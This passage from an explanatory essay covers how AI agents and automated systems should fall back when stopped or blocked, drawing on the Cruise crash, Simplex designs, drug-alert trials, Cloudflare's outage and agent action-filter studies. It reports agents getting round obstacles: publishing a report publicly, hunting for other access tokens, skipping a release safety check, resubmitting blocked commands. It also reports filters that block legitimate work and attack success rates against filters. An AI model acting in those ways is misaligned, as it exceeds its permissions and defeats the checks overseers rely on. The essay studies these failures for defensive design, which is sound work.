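| Charge the card | Refund the charge | The customer lacked the money for several days, and perhaps paid an overdraft fee |
| Book the courier | Cancel the booking | After collection, the parcel has to come back |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |

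In-flight actions complicate the clean-up. Suppose the harness sent the charge and the operator killed the process before the bank replied. If the clean-up code requests a refund at once, the bank may find nothing to refund and complete the charge a second later. If the code assumes that the charge failed, the customer pays for nothing. A careful clean-up would go through these steps:

1. Prevent the old run from starting anything new.
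2. Ask the bank, using the charge's key, whether the payment went through, and keep asking until the answer is final.
3. If it did, request a refund with its own key, so that a repeated request does not pay the customer twice.
4. Release the reserved machine.
5. Record the result and tell the customer.

The second step works only if the harness saved the key to permanent storage before sending the charge. If it saved the key afterwards, a stop in between would leave the clean-up without the key it needs.

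Compensations can fail as well. If an operator stops the agent with 60 orders waiting for shipment approval, the clean-up has to make 60 refunds and 60 releases. If the failure rate is 1 per cent, about one of these 120 steps can be expected to fail, so a person needs a list of the orders that the code could not repair.

Researchers have begun to build this pattern into agents, and Khan describes two such systems. Atomix delays the effects it can and compensates for the others if the task aborts. SagaLLM applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. Both assume that an action has a workable compensation. Khan compares their designs with SoundGate's but did not run them against it, and does not report how often either restores the right state after a stop. That figure matters most to the shop, and measuring it would require interrupting an agent at every point in a task, including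 while the bank is processing a charge. Few deployed agents may be ready for such a test. Perez, citing a 2025 survey of agent security, reports that many still lack rollback or other transactional safeguards.

Some effects cannot be undone. Nobody can take back an email a customer has read, or confidential data a stranger has copied. A deleted file is gone if there is no backup, and money transferred to a fraudster is usually gone once the fraudster has withdrawn it. Physical actions are often irreversible too. Other effects can be undone only for a while. The courier booking, for example, is easy to cancel until the van arrives.

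A designer can therefore limit the damage from a stop by putting the irreversible steps last. The shop could reserve the machine, authorise the card without taking the money, and book the courier. It would collect the payment and email the customer only when the courier picks up the parcel. If the agent stopped before then, the reservation and the authorisation would lapse, and the shop would have at most a courier booking to cancel. When an action has several phases, Khan suggests requiring human approval for the phase that cannot be undone. For this order, a manager would approve the parcel's release to the courier.

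## What should an agent do when it cannot safely continue?

Often nobody presses a stop button, so the agent's software has to choose a fallback. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car's software chose the wrong fallback.

### A car that stopped and then moved

At about 9:29 that evening, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing Market Street beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had walked into the far crosswalk against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before it hit her, slowing only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

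Cruise (2024) released two investigations of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one, mainly about the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines. The seconds after the impact went as follows.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision and classifies it as a side impact |
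| 0.23 | The front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts, because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another fallback, which stops the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet |

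According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software made the car pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had classified the collision as frontal. The software worked out the point of impact from its last tracking data, but the pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

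A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed put despite mistakenly detecting a side impact.

The car stopped again because the dragging made one wheel turn out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, Koopman notes, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

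Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Like the stall protection on the Qantas flight, the fallback worked as designed but used wrong information. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

Exponent was working for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complains that the published version is so heavily redacted that even the number of cameras on the car is missing. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. But the findings about the pullover count against Cruise, which makes them easier to believe. Smith also objects to summing up the crash as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because that leaves out the driver who hit her first and fled. The objection is fair, but the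 dragging had a separate cause, as Cruise's recall report confirms.

### Why a "minimal risk condition" can be dangerous

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International. Koopman points out that it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. The definition also describes the car's final state, whereas the danger in San Francisco arose while the car was moving to reach that state.

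For malfunctions, as distinct from collisions, Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how much driving ability the car had left.

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
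| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually under the secondary system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This ranking is sensible for a car with a broken part, but the more ambitious fallbacks also require more knowledge of the surroundings. A car needs little more than brakes to stop in its lane, while pulling over safely also requires a correct map, a clear path and no one under the car. The car in San Francisco was mechanically able to pull over but lacked the information to do so safely.

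Always stopping in the lane would not solve the problem either, because stopping is right when someone is under the car but wrong on a railway crossing. In 2024, Cruise recalled its software because cars could brake unexpectedly when another road user was close behind. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, identifies the risk as a rear-end collision, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists 1,194 affected units.

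No fixed rule can be safe if two situations produce the same sensor readings but need opposite responses. Cruise's software mistook a pedestrian trapped under the car for one who had bounced off its side. The designer can choose the less harmful mistake, or have the car wait until better information arrives. In this case, either approach would keep the car still, because moving too soon may drag someone, while waiting needlessly for half a minute blocks a lane.

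Koopman therefore recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, so a ten-second pause would have given them a live view before the car moved, but the car paused for only a twentieth of a second. The remote link was useful later, about eight minutes after the crash, when emergency crews used it to ask the staff to keep the car where it was.

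Waiting can also cause harm. Driverless cars, sometimes several at once, had already become stranded in San Francisco, blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged a design that clears the road quickly. If so, Cruise's attempt to stop its cars from blocking roads helped to produce another harmful fallback.

The company updated the software and says the car would have remained stationary with the new version. It estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. The old software was on 950 units. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise staff had used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a crash, but designers have to plan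 for events that sound absurd when a fleet drives this much.

### Switching to a simple backup

The car relied on the same object tracking and map for normal driving and for deciding to pull over, so the same errors affected both. Runtime assurance avoids this by giving control to a separate, simpler system before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

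Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes along a loading dock with an open edge. A Simplex design for it has four parts:

- The complex controller, here a neural network, drives the robot quickly and efficiently. Nobody can prove that it will never drive off the edge.
- The backup controller only brakes in a straight line until the robot stands still. Engineers can calculate and test how far that takes.
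- The monitor measures the robot's speed and its distance from the edge.
- The switch connects the motors to one controller or the other.

At each check, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still stop the robot in time if the network behaved as badly as possible until the next check. If so, the network keeps control. Otherwise, the switch immediately hands the motors to the backup.

The calculation depends heavily on delays. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, so up to 0.3 seconds can pass before the robot slows. In that time, the network might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The robot would then travel 0.645 metres, reach 2.3 metres per second, and need another 2.645 metres to stop. The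 backup must therefore take over while the robot is still about

0.645 + 2.645 ≈ 3.3 metres

from the edge. If the monitor waited until 2 metres remained, the robot would go over at more than 1 metre per second, even if the network had not accelerated.

This design is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. They need an accurate position, a correct braking figure and a working switch, all of which are much easier to test. The robot loses some performance because it must stay 3.3 metres from the edge at full speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the same calculation gives only about half a metre, so the robot can still work near the edge if it moves slowly.

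A similar design could protect an online shop that lets an agent change its prices. The backup would be an ordinary program that blocks further changes and restores the last approved price list. It works only if that list still exists and the program's credentials are valid. The monitor must therefore stop the agent from deleting the saved list, even though the deletion would not immediately affect customers. An action filter that checked only for immediate harm would allow the deletion.

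Monitoring the shop's agent is harder than monitoring the robot. Physics limits how far a robot can travel in 0.3 seconds, but no comparable law limits what an agent can do with its next tool call. Someone has to list the conditions that recovery depends on, and may forget one. Restricting the agent's tools makes the list shorter and more reliable.

### Can the fallback finish in time?

For any fallback, the time it needs must fit within the process safety time:

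detection time + switching time + recovery time < process safety time.

Each figure on the left should be the slowest credible one, because an average would leave the system unprotected when it responds more slowly than usual. For a moving robot, it is better to calculate in metres, as above, because braking also delays its arrival at the edge.

Suppose the shop's new prices go live 60 seconds after the agent writes them. Its monitor compares the new prices with the old ones every 20 seconds and takes 5 seconds to do so. The harness needs 2 seconds to cut off the agent's access, and the backup program needs 15 seconds to restore the old list. The total is

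20 + 5 + 2 + 15 = 42 seconds,

which leaves 18 seconds to spare.

Now suppose the monitor alerts a person, who answers after 15 minutes and then starts the same backup program. The total becomes 42 + 900 = 942 seconds, and customers see the wrong prices for 882 of them. If the shop takes an order every 10 seconds, it accepts about 88 orders at those prices. A faster monitor would hardly help, because even with instant detection the total would be 917 seconds.

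If 15 minutes is only the average, the person will sometimes answer sooner. To prevent the harm, they would have to answer within the 18 spare seconds. If response times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the chance of that is

1 − e^(−18/900) ≈ 2 per cent.

A handover can work if something else prevents the harm in the meantime. The harness could restore the old prices at once and then have the person check whether the new ones were right. The old prices must be able to stay in place for much longer than the average response time, because with the same distribution, one response in 20 takes more than 45 minutes and one in 100 more than 69.

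Software designers can also lengthen the process safety time, which plant engineers seldom can. If prices went live two hours after the agent wrote them, a person would fail to answer in time only about once in 2,800 alerts, but every legitimate price change would also wait two hours. That delay hardly matters for annual price reviews, but it would be unacceptable for airline tickets.

### A robot stuck behind a pillar

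A backup controller takes over completely. Some robots instead have a safety filter that changes each command as little as possible to keep the robot out of danger. These changes can leave the robot unable to finish its task, even though nothing has broken.

Many such filters use a control barrier function. This is a formula, usually written *h*, that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative where it is in danger. For a small robot near a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre, a suitable formula is

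*h* = *d*² − 1,

where *d* is the robot's distance in metres from the pillar's centre. The filter allows only movements for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*.

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. At the pillar's surface, *h* is zero, so the robot may not reduce it further.

If the robot heads straight for the pillar's centre at speed *v*, then *h* falls at a rate of 2*dv*. With α set to 1 per second, the filter therefore allows a speed of at most

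*v* = (*d*² − 1) / (2*d*).

That is 0.75 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, less than 0.1 at 1.1 metres, and zero at the surface. The robot slows smoothly and never hits the pillar.

But if the robot's destination is directly behind the pillar, the main controller keeps commanding 1 metre per second straight ahead. The filter removes the forward motion, and the command contains no sideways motion, so the robot stops. Engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium, and a robot that can make no further progress is in deadlock. Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle can also deadlock, since each one's filter treats the other as an obstacle.

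Small random movements help free a robot stuck behind a round pillar, but not one stuck behind a wide, flat shelf. If a push moves the robot slightly to the left of the pillar's centre line, the robot slides further around the curved surface as its controller tries to move forward. At the shelf, the same push puts the destination slightly to the robot's right, so the controller steers it back to where it was stuck.

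Researchers have proposed several more reliable fixes. A designer can add a rule that makes the robot circle an obstacle in a fixed direction, such as left, when the filter has removed most of its forward motion. This fails if that direction leads to a dead end. Robots that meet in an aisle can follow fixed priorities, so that one backs out for the other if there is room behind it. Designers can also develop the main controller and the barrier function together to eliminate stable sticking points. A smooth control rule always leaves at least one sticking point per obstacle, but careful design can make each one unstable, so that a small push frees the robot.

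The most general remedy is a route planner with a map of the whole floor. If the controller has commanded movement for five seconds and the robot has hardly moved, the planner calculates another route. The filter stays on during rerouting, so the robot is no less safe. Relaxing the filter after a delay would be simpler, but it would let the robot bypass the filter by waiting.

Software agents can get stuck in a similar way. If an action filter blocks a command and the agent keeps submitting slight variations of it, the agent does no harm but makes no progress. Claude Code's limit on repeated refusals breaks this loop without switching the filter off. Because a motionless robot may be blocking a fire exit, designers still have to consider what happens while an agent is stuck.

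### Fallbacks for software agents

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers overnight, installing updates and deleting old logs before the disks fill up. Halfway through the night, a monitor flags its behaviour as suspicious. The harness could use any of the following fallbacks, but each is unsafe in some circumstances.

| Fallback | Advantage | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Changes nothing and can end at any time | The situation gets worse by itself |
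| Read-only mode | The agent can still diagnose the problem and report it | Reading can leak data, or a half-finished change is causing harm |
| Narrower permissions | Low-risk work continues | The agent can still start things that it can no longer reverse |
| Weaker model | The task continues with less capacity for serious misuse | The task is too hard for the weaker model |
| Handover to a person | The person may have knowledge and authority that the agent lacks | The harm arrives before the answer, or the person lacks the facts |
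| Abandon the task | The agent makes no further changes | The task was preventing harm, or stopping halfway is dangerous |

How long the agent can safely wait depends on the servers. If logs grow by 10 gigabytes an hour on a disk with 40 gigabytes free, the disk will be full in four hours, and programs that need to write to it will start to fail. The harness should set a time limit when the wait begins and have another fallback ready in case the limit is reached.

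An agent in read-only mode can still leak data, because reading a web page means sending a request, and the requested address can contain confidential text. An attacker who has planted instructions in a log file could use such requests to extract customer records, even if the agent cannot change any files. A safe read-only mode therefore has to restrict outside connections too. Read-only mode also prevents the agent from finishing work it has started. If the agent has taken a server out of service to update it, the server stays out of service until someone else puts it back.

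Narrowing an agent's permissions can create a similar problem. If the harness withdraws permission to start servers but leaves permission to stop them, the agent can cause an outage that it cannot end. A reasonable rule is to leave an action available only if the agent can also reverse it. The harness should therefore withdraw permission for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a log.

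### Switching to a weaker model

In 2026, Anthropic adopted one of these fallbacks for its own models, routing flagged requests to a weaker model. This makes sense when the danger comes from what a highly capable model could help someone do. It also makes a false flag less harmful, because the user still gets an answer.

The threshold formula for false trips can be extended to show when this is better than refusing. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs the user 10 euros in lost work, and a poorer answer from the weaker model costs 2 euros. If the request is harmful, the stronger model's help leads to 1,000 euros of damage and the weaker model's to 500. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful. The expected costs are

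- 1,000*p* for the stronger model,
- 2(1 − *p*) + 500*p* for the weaker model, and
- 10(1 − *p*) for a refusal.

The stronger model is the best choice when *p* is below about 0.4 per cent, the weaker model is best between about 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, and refusal is best above that. If the weaker model could do nearly as much damage as the stronger one, it would not be the best choice at any value of *p*, and a company that kept using it would be accepting harm to avoid annoying its users.

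The calculation applies to a single question and answer. Switching to a weaker model in the middle of a long task can create a new hazard. If the maintenance agent is halfway through moving a database, a weaker model may misread which records have already moved, or follow a planted instruction that the stronger model would have recognised. Unlike the backup in a Simplex design, a weaker model is still a complex controller, and nobody has proved that it can bring the task to a safe state. The harness could let ordinary code complete or reverse the current step before switching. It should also notify the user of the switch, since a user who thinks the stronger model is still running may check the results less carefully.

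Handing over to a person has a related weakness, because a supervisor who knows no more than whoever is asking adds little protection, as at Sterigenics. The person taking over needs to know which steps the agent has completed, what the monitor flagged, and how long the current state can last. The harness should compile this information from its own records, because the agent's account may contain the same mistake that triggered the alert.

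### When failing is the right outcome

Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft published the 37-page draft in September 2026 and intends it to guide its model development in 2027 and beyond.

There is a strong argument against letting an agent work around a filter that blocks its action, because agents can replan. A blocked agent may already have a plausible reason for going ahead. If that reason were enough to justify a workaround, the filter would stop only agents without one. It would be least effective against a capable agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

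But whether it is safe to fail a task depends on the state the agent leaves things in. If the maintenance agent lacks permission for the last step of a database move, it complies with Microsoft's rule by stopping there, which may leave customers' records split between two systems. Before the agent starts, someone needs to decide what state the systems should be left in if the task fails at each stage, and make sure ordinary code can put them in that state. The harness can also check in advance that the agent has every permission the task requires, so that a missing permission stops the task before the agent changes anything.

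The decision is harder when the agent's task protects someone. Suppose an agent monitors the temperature of a hospital's vaccine refrigerator, and a limit on outgoing messages prevents it from reporting that the refrigerator is getting warm. If the agent obeys the limit and gives up without alerting anyone, the vaccines spoil. But if the agent is allowed to decide when a limit no longer applies, it could exempt itself from any other limit too. It is safer for the hospital to set up a separate alarm channel beforehand, exempt from the message limit, that the agent can use only to call for help. An independent thermometer alarm should also be in place in case the agent fails altogether.

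## When does blocking a single action make matters worse?

The vaccine refrigerator is an invented case, but a real hospital computer system has delayed treatment by blocking orders. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of an alert that stopped doctors from prescribing two drugs together. Their 2010 report in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* is the best controlled evidence that a filter can work as intended and still do harm.

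### A drug alert that ended early

A trial at two medical centres in Philadelphia tested a computer block on orders that would have a patient take both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist called the doctor after such an order, which was the usual practice. In the other group, the computer imposed what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop", blocking the order and requiring the doctor to phone the pharmacy to continue, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

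The block made doctors more likely to respond as the researchers wanted, by not re-entering the order within ten minutes. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that this happened after 57.2 per cent of alerts in the blocked group (111 of 194) and 13.5 per cent in the control group (20 of 148). But after six months the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the blocked group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. Some went without for up to three days because the prescriber became distracted, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health publication.

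Penn Medicine wrote that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying the alert "actually hurt people". He may have counted the delay itself as a harm.

If the blocked group had behaved like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have had the desired response. The block therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders, or 21 for each delayed treatment. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the alert was worth having only if more than about one in 21 of those orders would have caused such a bleed. The trial did not measure that, and its main measure could not detect the delays, because a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed would have counted as a success.

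The trial is unusual among studies of medical alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It singles out the four delays and a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

The trial supports a fairly narrow conclusion for software agents, that anyone evaluating an action filter should follow the blocked tasks to their end as well as count the bad actions it prevents. The rate of four delays in 194 alerts does not carry over to agents. A harness can keep a list of blocked actions, so they are less likely to be forgotten than an order blocked just before a doctor is called away. But an agent may also respond to a block by submitting many variations of the same action, which few doctors would do with a prescription.

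### Stopping between two steps

The harm from blocking an action depends on when in a task the block happens. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a shop's website uses to reach its database. It first sets the new password on the database, then writes it into the website's settings. If a filter blocks the first step, it only delays the change. If it blocks the second, perhaps because writing a password to a file looks like a leak, the website can no longer log in to the database and the shop goes offline.

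Filters are most likely to block an action wrongly when it uses a tool that repairs depend on. In the tests in *StepGuard* (2026), 43.6 per cent of false blocks were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Tools that delete records, issue refunds or restart servers are sensitive, and an agent also needs them to make repairs.

One remedy is to pair each block with a repair. In *SafeHarness* (2026), when the filter classifies an action as caused by planted instructions, it blocks the action and the harness returns to its last checkpoint, a saved earlier state. In the password example, this would restore the old password. Returning to a checkpoint cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so the harness still needs a way to compensate for those. A simpler precaution is to check both password steps before the agent performs either.

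Some filters instead end the whole run at the first block. The one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) does this, and it also treats an error or a timeout in the filter as a block. This works well in an experiment, but in a shop, a filter timeout between the two password steps would end the run and take the website down.

### Legitimate work that cannot proceed

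A strict filter can also stop so much ordinary work that the agent is of little use. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that checks every tool call against written rules. The filter is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and comes with a proof that it applies its rules exactly as specified.

In one test, a filter let agents read customers' own records and public data but blocked them from changing anything. Direct attacks, in which the user's own request was malicious, succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time, down from 57.9 per cent without the filter. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Completion stayed at about 75 per cent in the telecoms tasks, which rarely needed changes. In the medical tasks, the rules forbade registering a patient, a step that other work depended on.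 The mathematical proof does not prevent this problem, because the filter correctly applied rules that did not suit the job.

The researchers point out that a policy permitting legitimate changes would give less protection than these rules suggest. The result still shows that a low attack rate can be misleading on its own, since an agent that can do almost nothing is hard to misuse.

### Retries and worse routes

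Agents that are refused without being told why often try again. In the Lean experiment, one small model that received such refusals made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or nearly two attempts per action.

Other agents respond to a block by trying a different route, which may be worse than the first. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude could not upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case from Anthropic, an agent that failed to log in began searching files for other access tokens, which might have been meant for different tasks. When a safety check failed before a software release, a third agent retried with an option that skips the check.

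Technical faults or ordinary checks caused these obstacles, and Anthropic says its action filter stops such workarounds. But an agent that works around a failed upload may also try to work around the filter. The filter then has to recognise the second route as well as the first, and the second may use a tool the filter doesn't cover. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens.

### Refusing with a reason

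The Lean experiment comes closest to directly testing whether explaining a block to the agent helps. Sankar and colleagues gave five Qwen models the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each model attempted 278 tasks under each of three conditions. The first had no filter. In the second, a blocked agent learned only that its call had not gone through. In the third, the agent also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

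| | No filter | Refusal only | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a judge model found a broken policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Explaining why an action was blocked reduced pointless retries and helped agents meet the missing condition. The share of blocked actions that later went through rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The two-point gain in completed tasks and the slight rise in policy violations could both be due to chance. The judge was also one of the five models tested, and it sometimes flagged actions that the rules allowed. Even with an explanation, more than 90 per cent of blocked actions never went through, though many of these were actions the agent should not have taken.

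In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in tasks that attackers had tampered with. Their filter can let an action proceed, refuse the task, or tell the agent what to avoid and have it revise its plan. The agent gets up to three attempts to revise. They compared an untrained model as the filter, which often refused, with one trained to prefer revision when the user's original request was harmless. The figures below are averages over four agents.

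| | No filter | Untrained filter | Filter trained to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack hidden in a tool's output: attack succeeds | 69.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Attack hidden in a tool's output: user's task completed | 41.5% | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| Attack added to the user's request: attack succeeds | 79.9% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Attack added to the user's request: user's task completed | 15.4% | 26.3% | 64.5% |

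For attacks hidden in a tool's output, the trained filter allowed 46 more completed tasks per hundred and 2.4 more successful attacks, or about 19 extra completed tasks for each extra successful attack. It is the better choice unless a successful attack does more than 19 times as much harm as a completed task does good. For attacks in the user's request, the ratio is only about five to one. A shop might accept either ratio for an agent that answers questions about stock, but neither for one with access to customers' card details.

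Training changed the filter's judgment as well as its advice, which confounds the comparison of refusal with explanation. Every test case also contained an attack, so the table has no data on ordinary use.

Feedback does not always let the agent finish the user's task. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes an earlier system that also returns feedback, and reports fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks than with filters that simply end the run. But when Sun and colleagues tested that system on the model Kimi-2.5 with attacks hidden in tool outputs, the agent completed only 10 per cent of its tasks, compared with 58 per cent with no filter and 75 per cent with their own. Sun and colleagues note that the older system gives only a generic hint to try safer tool calls, and suggest that it stops attacks largely by blocking the agent or discouraging it from acting. They were testing a rival system,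 so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Explaining why an action was blocked can also show the agent how to get around the rule. If a filter tells the payment agent that it may not send more than 5,000 euros, the agent may send 3,000 twice. It is safer if the filter counts the running total and its message names a permitted alternative, such as asking the finance manager. Ordinary code can sometimes find such an alternative. After their experiment, Sankar and colleagues ran a search program on 252 blocked calls that contained a wrong value, such as the account to receive a refund. For 88 of them, the program found an alternative and proved that the rules allowed it, typically in two thousandths of a second. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. No agent has yet received such a correction during a task, so the effect on task success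 is unknown.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) replaces a filter's choice between allowing and blocking with three options: execute, ask the user, or refuse. Asking is useful because many calls are blocked for lack of an answer from the user. Of the 1,702 calls that the Lean filter stopped, 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed. Asking too often brings back approval fatigue, so it makes sense to let the agent try a correction first. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the filter alerts a person only after the agent has used up its retries, and attaches the full history and every earlier objection.

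Some commercial products already block single actions and return an explanation to the agent. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe such a filter for the programming agent Cursor, made by the company they work for. The filter blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations. Gomes and McPeak do not publish how many harmful actions get through, so the figures show that the filter is convenient but not whether it is safe.

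### When the filter itself breaks

A filter can crash, time out or receive bad data. It fails open if the harness then lets actions through unchecked, and fails closed if the harness blocks them. In the Lean experiment, which used a filter that fails closed, 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls were stopped by faults in the software connecting the filter to the tasks rather than by the filter's rules.

An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows the effect of failing closed on a large scale. Cloudflare's servers stand between millions of websites and their visitors. One of its features gives low scores to requests that probably come from automated programs, or bots, and website owners can block those requests. The scoring model uses a file that lists the traits to examine. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

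Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The scoring software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software began failing at 11:28.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer version crashed and returned an error page for all traffic that depended on the scoring feature. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real visitors, while websites that did not use them were unaffected. Like the false readings on the Qantas flight, the zero scores were wrong but looked valid.

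The failure also made repair harder. Cloudflare's login page uses another of its products to check that visitors are human, and that product had stopped loading, so most customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings page. Cloudflare staff at first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. Engineers put back an older file, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

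Cloudflare Access, which controls who can enter a company's internal applications, failed closed. For much of the outage, most people who tried to log in got an error page. That was disruptive, but letting everyone in would have been worse for customers.

Cloudflare finished a programme of repairs in 2026. If new data are unusable, its software now keeps the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no earlier version, the software fails open or closed, as engineers have decided in advance for each case. Bot scoring now fails open, because Cloudflare considers some unfiltered traffic much better than no traffic. The company has also built backup ways for its staff to log in to 18 essential services.

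Failing stale works for an agent's written rules, since yesterday's list of approved suppliers is usually still good today. It doesn't work for a language model that judges each new action, because there is no earlier verdict to reuse. In that case, the harness can fall back on a short list, written in ordinary code, of actions that are always allowed.

### Choosing by type of action

A single rule for the whole agent is easier to test, but it will be wrong for some of the agent's actions. The threshold formula for false trips shows why. When the filter is down, the chance that an action is harmful is the base rate. If a hold prevents all the harm, holding is better when that chance exceeds the threshold *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm from a needless hold and *H* the harm from a bad action. The values of *C* and *H* in this table are invented.

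| Action | *C* | *H* | Threshold | If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful | If 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a warm vaccine refrigerator | €10,000 | €10 | 99.9% | Allow | Allow |
| Look up an order | €0.10 | €5 | 2% | Allow | Allow |
| Send a discount code | €1 | €200 | 0.5% | Allow | Hold |
| Change a supplier's bank details | €2 | €50,000 | 0.004% | Hold | Hold |

The last column matters because filters do not always break at random. If an attacker can make the filter fail, harmful actions will be far more common than usual during the failure, so the discount code should fail closed. A designer who can't rule out such an attack should use the higher rate.

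The harm from holding an action also grows with time. An update to a supplier's bank details can wait a day but not a month, so a person should be required to resolve held actions by a deadline.

General-purpose tools are the main difficulty with this approach. A shell command, an instruction to the operating system, can look up an order or erase a disk, so "runs a shell command" is too broad to be a useful type of action. The Lean filter blocks any tool whose effects it cannot model, and calls to such tools made up 13 per cent of those it stopped during attacks. Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent narrow tools, such as one that only looks up orders.

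### Filters that stop the defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case in which safety filters blocked requests from people responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company needed to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

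The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. With it they finished in hours an analysis that they say would normally take days. The disclosure does not estimate how much time was lost to the blocks, and the staff were analyzing recorded activity, so the episode does not show that the filters let the intrusion spread. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in an interview with Fortune (2026) that defenders need tools that will not refuse to examine malicious material during an incident. The company's business is hosting open models, which gives him an interest in that conclusion. Its disclosure is more restrained and states that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

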